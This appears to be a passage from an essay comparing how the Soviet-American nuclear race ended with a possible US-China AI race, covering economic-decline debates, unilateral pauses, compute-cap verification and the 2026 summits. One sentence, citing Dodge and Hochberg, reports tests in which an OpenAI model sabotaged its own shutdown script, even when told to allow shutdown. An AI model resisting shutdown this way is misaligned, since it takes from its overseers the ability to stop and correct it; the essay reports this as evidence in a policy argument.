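Brooks and Wohlforth had tried to settle the matter by looking at the hard-liners. If new ideas drove the policy, officials who rejected those ideas should have drawn different conclusions from the same economy, but many did not. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the coup against Gorbachev in 1991, later said that the Soviet Union lacked the power to oppose the NATO countries and had to find an alternative to the arms race. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev told George Shultz in December 1987 that the Soviet Union was in trouble and had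 therefore accepted "such a lopsided deal" on medium-range missiles.

English objected that Yazov owed his post to Gorbachev and that old hard-liners had reasons to hide any alternatives they had favoured. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) reply in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* that many Russians were nostalgic for the Soviet Union by 1999, when some of these men gave their interviews, so anyone who had fought the retreat would have wanted credit for doing so. Only Baklanov seems to have tried to resist it, with a memo arguing that defence was not a major burden, and the memo had no effect.

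This is a good answer to English's point about motives. But Brown's account suggests another reason for the officials' silence. The Soviet system gave its general secretary so much authority that officials could dislike a policy and still go along with it, so their silence is weak evidence that they agreed.

English did find one rival plan. General Makhmut Gareev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, said in an interview that he and his superior had wanted to drop expensive allies in the developing world, stay out of a costly war in Afghanistan and stop copying the American arsenal weapon for weapon. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that this was retrenchment too. Gareev also mentioned a smaller army, fewer troops in Eastern Europe and an end to building aircraft carriers.

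But Gareev also wanted a crash programme in military electronics. Brooks and Wohlforth treat this as unrealistic, since the military already took 80 per cent of science spending. They may be right, but the plan still supports English's argument, because a government that followed it would have cut its forces without making peace. It would have used the money saved on less useful parts of the arms race to compete harder in the most important one.

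More broadly, Brooks and Wohlforth answer that their claim was about probabilities. Decline, they say, made retrenchment the most likely response but not the only possible one, and English does not say how likely he thinks the alternatives were. They also concede that their argument explains how new thinking won over sceptics and became policy better than it explains where it came from. The two sides are therefore closer than their tone suggests. Decline explains why Moscow wanted to spend less, but it is a much poorer explanation of why Gorbachev wanted to abolish nuclear weapons or why he offered to go further on inspections than the Americans did.

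### What Moscow knew, and when

If economic pressure drove the concessions, they should have grown as the pressure grew. The figures in this table come from Brooks and Wohlforth.

| Year | Growth in output (%) | Budget deficit (% of GDP) | Internal debt (% of GDP) | Main event in Soviet foreign policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 20 | Reykjavik |
| 1987 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 22 | INF Treaty |
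| 1988 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 36 | Announcement of the troop cuts |
| 1989 | 1.5 | 11 | 43 | Communist governments fall in Eastern Europe |

Soviet leaders knew about the economic decline well before 1986. Politburo transcripts from 1980 to 1984 contain many worried remarks about it, and Gorbachev said in December 1984 that the country needed much faster growth to enter the new millennium as a great power. But he did not act as if he faced an emergency. He raised the military budget, tried to end the war in Afghanistan by escalating it, and agreed to send more arms to Soviet allies in the developing world. The economy grew in 1986 because of a good harvest. His biographer William Taubman quotes his later regret that the leadership had not told people "the painful truth" about the economy in 1985–86 and had then missed the right time for reform in 1987–88.

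By 1988 Gorbachev's attempt to speed up the economy had failed and the deficit had more than tripled. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that his foreign policy became truly radical only then. The troop cuts of that December fit their account well. Robert English thinks Gorbachev had intended such cuts all along, but if so, it is hard to see why he first raised military spending.

The economic explanation fits the earlier steps less well. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests, offered deep cuts at Reykjavik and accepted inspections before the public finances collapsed. Brooks and Wohlforth could fairly say that an offer commits a country to nothing until somebody accepts it, and that Gorbachev was still hoping to retreat on good terms. The INF Treaty is harder for them to explain. Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, when the deficit was about half what it would be two years later, and it required the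 Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

The timing suggests that the ideas shaped the early offers and that the shortage of money did more to bring about the large unilateral cuts. Vladislav Zubok goes further in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* and considers Gorbachev's reform agenda, new thinking and personality at least as important as outside pressures. In an account published by the Hoover Institution, Gorbachev's aide Chernyaev gave new thinking the central role, although he had helped make the policy and had a stake in its reputation.

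### Where Rhodes stands

Rhodes attributes the retreat to both economic pressure and a change in Gorbachev's thinking. He said in a Carnegie Council talk that the countryside received only 10 per cent of national resources while producing a much higher share of the country's goods. In his account, the need for money led Gorbachev to question the American threat, and his answer made it seem safe to cut the defence budget.

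The historian Timothy Naftali, in his New York Sun review of the book, *Reviving the Great Man Theory*, thinks Gorbachev acted less from fear of America than because he recognised how weak the Soviet system was. As late as the 1970s, the Soviet Union could hardly feed its people, and much of the countryside had no paved roads. But Naftali agrees with Rhodes that the arms race could hardly have ended peacefully without the luck of having Reagan and Gorbachev in power at the same time. These judgements are compatible, because Brezhnev and his two successors also presided over a weakening economy and did not end the arms race.

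### When a rival will stop racing

If the economic-decline reading is right, a rival will stop when it can no longer afford to keep up and has no cheaper way to compete. Outsiders should watch its growth, its military burden and its access to foreign technology, and worry less about who leads it. They should also expect a long wait, since more than ten years passed between the Soviet slump of the mid-1970s and the troop cuts, and Gorbachev first responded to decline by spending more on weapons. A rival that is catching up doesn't face this economic pressure to stop, and one that is already ahead can decline for years without losing its lead.

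If English and Brown are right, a rival can stop while it still has the means to continue, but only under a leader who wants to stop and has the authority to overrule those who disagree. A weak economy would help that leader persuade colleagues. Outsiders might get very little warning. Heidar Aliev, who sat in the Politburo that chose Gorbachev, later said that none of its members had known he would be a reformer.

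## What carries over to the United States and China in AI

People who work on AI know Richard Rhodes mainly for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, his history of how the nuclear age began. In the 2023 interview *Richard Rhodes*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that the book had become a cult classic among AI researchers, who saw their own field in the story of the Manhattan Project. *Arsenals of Folly* has the advantage of describing how a race ended, but it is a less obvious guide to AI because it covers a time when nuclear weapons were four decades old and both governments knew roughly what they could do.

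Rhodes told Patel that AI would be at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. He thought people should certainly surround it with laws, which he said had worked to some extent for nuclear weapons. In Walker's interview *Richard Rhodes*, he said Reykjavik was in many ways the beginning of the end of the Cold War. He did not offer Gorbachev as a model for AI in either remark.

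Writers who apply nuclear history to AI often choose episodes other than Gorbachev's new thinking. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) starts from the four years when only the United States had the bomb, and a Hoover Institution essay draws on the late 1950s and early 1960s. Von Hippel presents Gorbachev's success as encouragement for the present, but he is writing about nuclear weapons. Anyone who wants to apply new thinking to the AI race therefore has to work out which parts of the story depended on the bomb.

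### Whether a lead still pays

Gorbachev could treat extra warheads as useless because a few hundred already deterred an attack. Nobody has found a similar point at which a country has enough AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. They point to Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic disclosed in April 2026. It had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old. A government that had such a model a year before its rival could repair its own computers and break into the rival's.

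Their own evidence also shows the limits of America's lead in AI, because a rival can use American systems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about thirty targets. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded.

A lead is also worth much less if nobody can control the technology. AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rhodes told Patel that the countries that worked on the bomb expected it to increase their national power, but it ended up limiting their power to make war. AI could limit governments in a similar way if they came to fear their own systems as much as their rival's.

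But fear of the technology does not necessarily stop a race. An essay from the Lowy Institute argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because certain defeat looks worse to them. Dodge and Hochberg, for example, conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible, even though they describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the testers had told it to allow the shutdown.

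A leader can reason this way without being foolish. Suppose she values winning at 100, a halt by both countries at 60, losing at 0 and an AI catastrophe at −100. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3 if one country races and 0.4 if both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning.

If her rival stops, racing on is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 and stopping is worth 60, so she should stop too. If her rival races, stopping is worth 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 100 = −30 and racing is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so she races, although both countries would be far better off if they stopped together. If she thought a single racer had only a 0.1 chance of causing a catastrophe, racing on alone would be worth 80, more than the 60 from stopping, so she would race even if her rival stopped.

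Common security can carry over to AI only between leaders who think the danger is large, and even they need some assurance about each other. Gorbachev needed less assurance because he could stop first and still have tens of thousands of warheads if he had misjudged the Americans.

### Slowing down alone

This difference is the main objection to unilateral steps in AI. Some people who favour an international agreement still oppose a pause by the United States alone. They accept that a nuclear power can cut its arsenal as a gesture of good faith and still deter an attack. But a country that slows its AI work gives up part of its lead, which it may need later. If the United States is twelve months ahead, it can use some of that time to test a dangerous system before release. If it pauses for six months while China continues, it will have only six months left when the systems are more dangerous.

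Supporters of a pause reply that China might feel less hurried and pause as well. If it raced on, they add, it might eventually get far enough ahead to have more time for safety than either country has now. That lead would reassure Americans only if they trusted Beijing to use the time well, and it would come only after a long period of close competition.

A better reply is that China might slow down because it would have less to copy. Even Dodge and Hochberg, who want the United States to speed up, think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its models on the output of Western ones. If half of China's progress depends on such copying, China would make only three months' progress during a six-month American pause, and a twelve-month American lead would shrink to nine months rather than six. Opponents answer that slowing China matters less now than it would later.

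The closest match to Gorbachev's test moratorium would be a short, public pause in the largest training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Governments could reverse it quickly. It would also raise the same suspicion the moratorium did, because a laboratory that has just finished training its next model loses little by stopping for a few months.

### What inspectors could count

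The INF Treaty worked because inspectors could count missiles. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI the same way, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They add that computing time, skilled engineers and the files that make up a trained model cannot be inspected or capped. They also expect China to cheat, as they say the Soviet Union did. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the section containing the verification argument, which they edited, but the argument still deserves an answer.

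A treaty could limit computing power instead of what models do. Suppose it caps any training run at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and one advanced chip performs at most 10¹⁵ a second. A site with 1,000 chips would need at least 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the cap, while one with 100,000 could reach it in about 28 hours. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large sites, which need a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. They would have to count the chips and check how they were being used, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers.

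Dodge and Hochberg's policy depends on some of the same abilities. They want strict controls on chips, on access to them over the internet and on "the chips already in the wild", which requires knowing where the chips are. A US rule described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) now requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries to identify their end users. Some senators also want the Commerce Department to track AI chips.

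The enforcement record so far is poor. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers that contained restricted chips, and Dodge and Hochberg list several other leaks. A treaty would at least give inspectors permission to enter Chinese data centres, which American customs officials lack. But the inspectors' job will get harder as China makes more of its own chips, because American sales records will cover a smaller share of the total. The cap would also need regular revision, because better methods let a developer do more with the same number of operations. DeepSeek reportedly trained a strong model in 2025 for less than $6 million.

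Gorbachev's government destroyed the missiles it had promised to destroy under the INF Treaty, which inspectors monitored, but it also continued a large secret biological weapons programme in breach of a 1972 convention that had no inspections. Goodwill at the top was evidently not enough to ensure compliance. Verifying an AI agreement would be more like verifying a ban on biological weapons than one on missiles, because much of the forbidden work looks like ordinary research.

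Deep limits would also make cheating more tempting. Rhodes told Walker that a missile shield too weak to stop 1,000 warheads might stop five or ten, so an imperfect defence becomes more threatening as arsenals shrink. Likewise, a hidden AI project that hardly matters during a race could give its owner a decisive lead after everybody else has stopped.

### Whether China can afford to continue

China is in a stronger economic position than the Soviet Union was. Its government has reported growth of about 5 per cent a year in the mid-2020s, and outside estimates usually put its military spending at around 2 per cent of output, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the Soviet Union. China also trades with the countries it competes against, and American officials say they want to reduce their dependence on China without cutting economic ties.

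The two positions are most alike in computing. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The best American chip China can buy is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, and Bessent said it had ordered few of them. His estimate needs some caution because he was defending his government's restrictions. The small orders could mean that Beijing prefers to spend the money on its own industry, which is a way of staying in the race.

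Dodge and Hochberg also think China is behind in hardware and in the large general-purpose models that other AI products build on. But they cite estimates that the West's advantage in key supplies will have a half-life of only five to ten years. The Soviet decline took longer than that to produce large unilateral cuts. China can also compete more cheaply than the Soviet Union could, by learning from American models and releasing its own versions at low prices. When DeepSeek did this in January 2025, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day.

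Cost is a weaker reason to end the AI race than it was to end the nuclear arms race. A warhead earns nothing in peacetime, so Gorbachev could save money by building fewer. Data centres, however, can bring in revenue and may make the rest of the economy more productive, so a government short of money might cut almost everything else before it cut AI.

Financial pressure could still slow the American side. According to the Hoover Institution's essay, money and physical limits are the only constraints on the race today. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, American companies would have to slow down, whatever their leaders thought of China. Beijing would have little reason to see this as restraint, because the companies would have slowed down for lack of money.

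### Who would play Gorbachev

Xi Jinping is an unlikely candidate for Gorbachev's role, because he sees Gorbachev above all as the man who lost the party and the country. In December 2012, a few weeks after he became party leader, Xi spoke to officials about why the Soviet Union had fallen. According to a leaked account, he blamed a loss of belief in the party's ideals and the party's loss of control over the army, and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist at the end.

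This does not rule out an agreement on AI. Xi's complaint is about political control at home, and a deal that restrained American companies as much as Chinese ones would not threaten that control. He also called on 16 July for measures to prevent AI risks, according to the NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. But a Chinese leader who made large concessions first, as Gorbachev did, would invite the comparison that Xi has taught his officials to fear.

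Gorbachev's rule that the side ahead should reduce its forces would apply to the United States, which leads in AI. President Trump has shown little interest in following it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports him saying that the main thing in the AI race is beating China. Congress would also limit a more willing president. The House has passed a bill to restrict China's remote access to American chips, and senators have proposed reviewing licences for chip sales.

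Gorbachev also faced limits. Rhodes told Walker that Gorbachev got the Politburo to approve his proposal to abolish nuclear weapons by presenting it as propaganda, and that the Politburo insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory. But once he had made a decision, the Soviet arms industry had no other customer. AI companies compete with each other as well as with China, and the Hoover Institution's essay treats the competition among companies as a second race.

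The American nuclear build-up was also a race among the armed services. By the early 1950s, Rhodes said, the Air Force controlled 47 per cent of the defence budget, and the Navy and then the Army decided they needed nuclear weapons too. A president and Congress could settle that contest by refusing to fund it. AI companies raise much of their money from investors and customers, so a president who wanted to stop them would need laws or regulations. The American and Chinese governments can both restrain their own companies, but neither has much reason to do so while it expects the other country's companies to carry on.

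### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Just before the Washington summit, the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit, they agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but Wang Zichen, a Chinese think-tank official, saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials as an effort to make stability last.

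The two governments described the new dialogue differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses the term AI. Two days later, a Chinese spokesman welcomed the talks but insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

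Agreeing to the dialogue and the channel is weak evidence that a government wants restraint. A government determined to win would sign almost as readily as a cautious one, because it gives up nothing and might learn something. If the determined government would sign with probability 0.9 and the cautious one with probability 0.95, an observer who thought there was a 0.3 chance that the other government wanted restraint should raise that only to about 0.31 after it signs. Berkowitz adds that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report.

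The channel could still prevent a disaster by letting one government explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. Commentators have compared it to the Cold War hotline, which opened in 1963, near the start of the long Soviet build-up, so governments can talk in a crisis and race the rest of the time. Using the new channel would be better evidence of a government's intentions than creating it was. A government that promptly reported an accident with its best model would expose a weakness and probably some of its capabilities, and a government bent on winning would hate to do either.

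Bessent hoped the dialogue would also cover ways to test advanced models before release. But Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging advice about tests is a small concession, while letting the other country's experts watch a test would be a much larger one, closer to what Gorbachev accepted in 1987.

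In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Xi and President Biden had made a similar commitment about nuclear weapons in 2024. The new promise is broader, but neither country can see inside the other's command system, and generals have their own reasons to want a human in charge. Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition.

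The chip restrictions cost the United States sales, but they signal that Washington means to keep its lead, which is the opposite of what Gorbachev wanted to show. The newest rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

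Washington may also have held back at times. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations. If so, the delay was a concession, but unlike Gorbachev's troop cuts, it was never announced, so Beijing could not have learned much from it.
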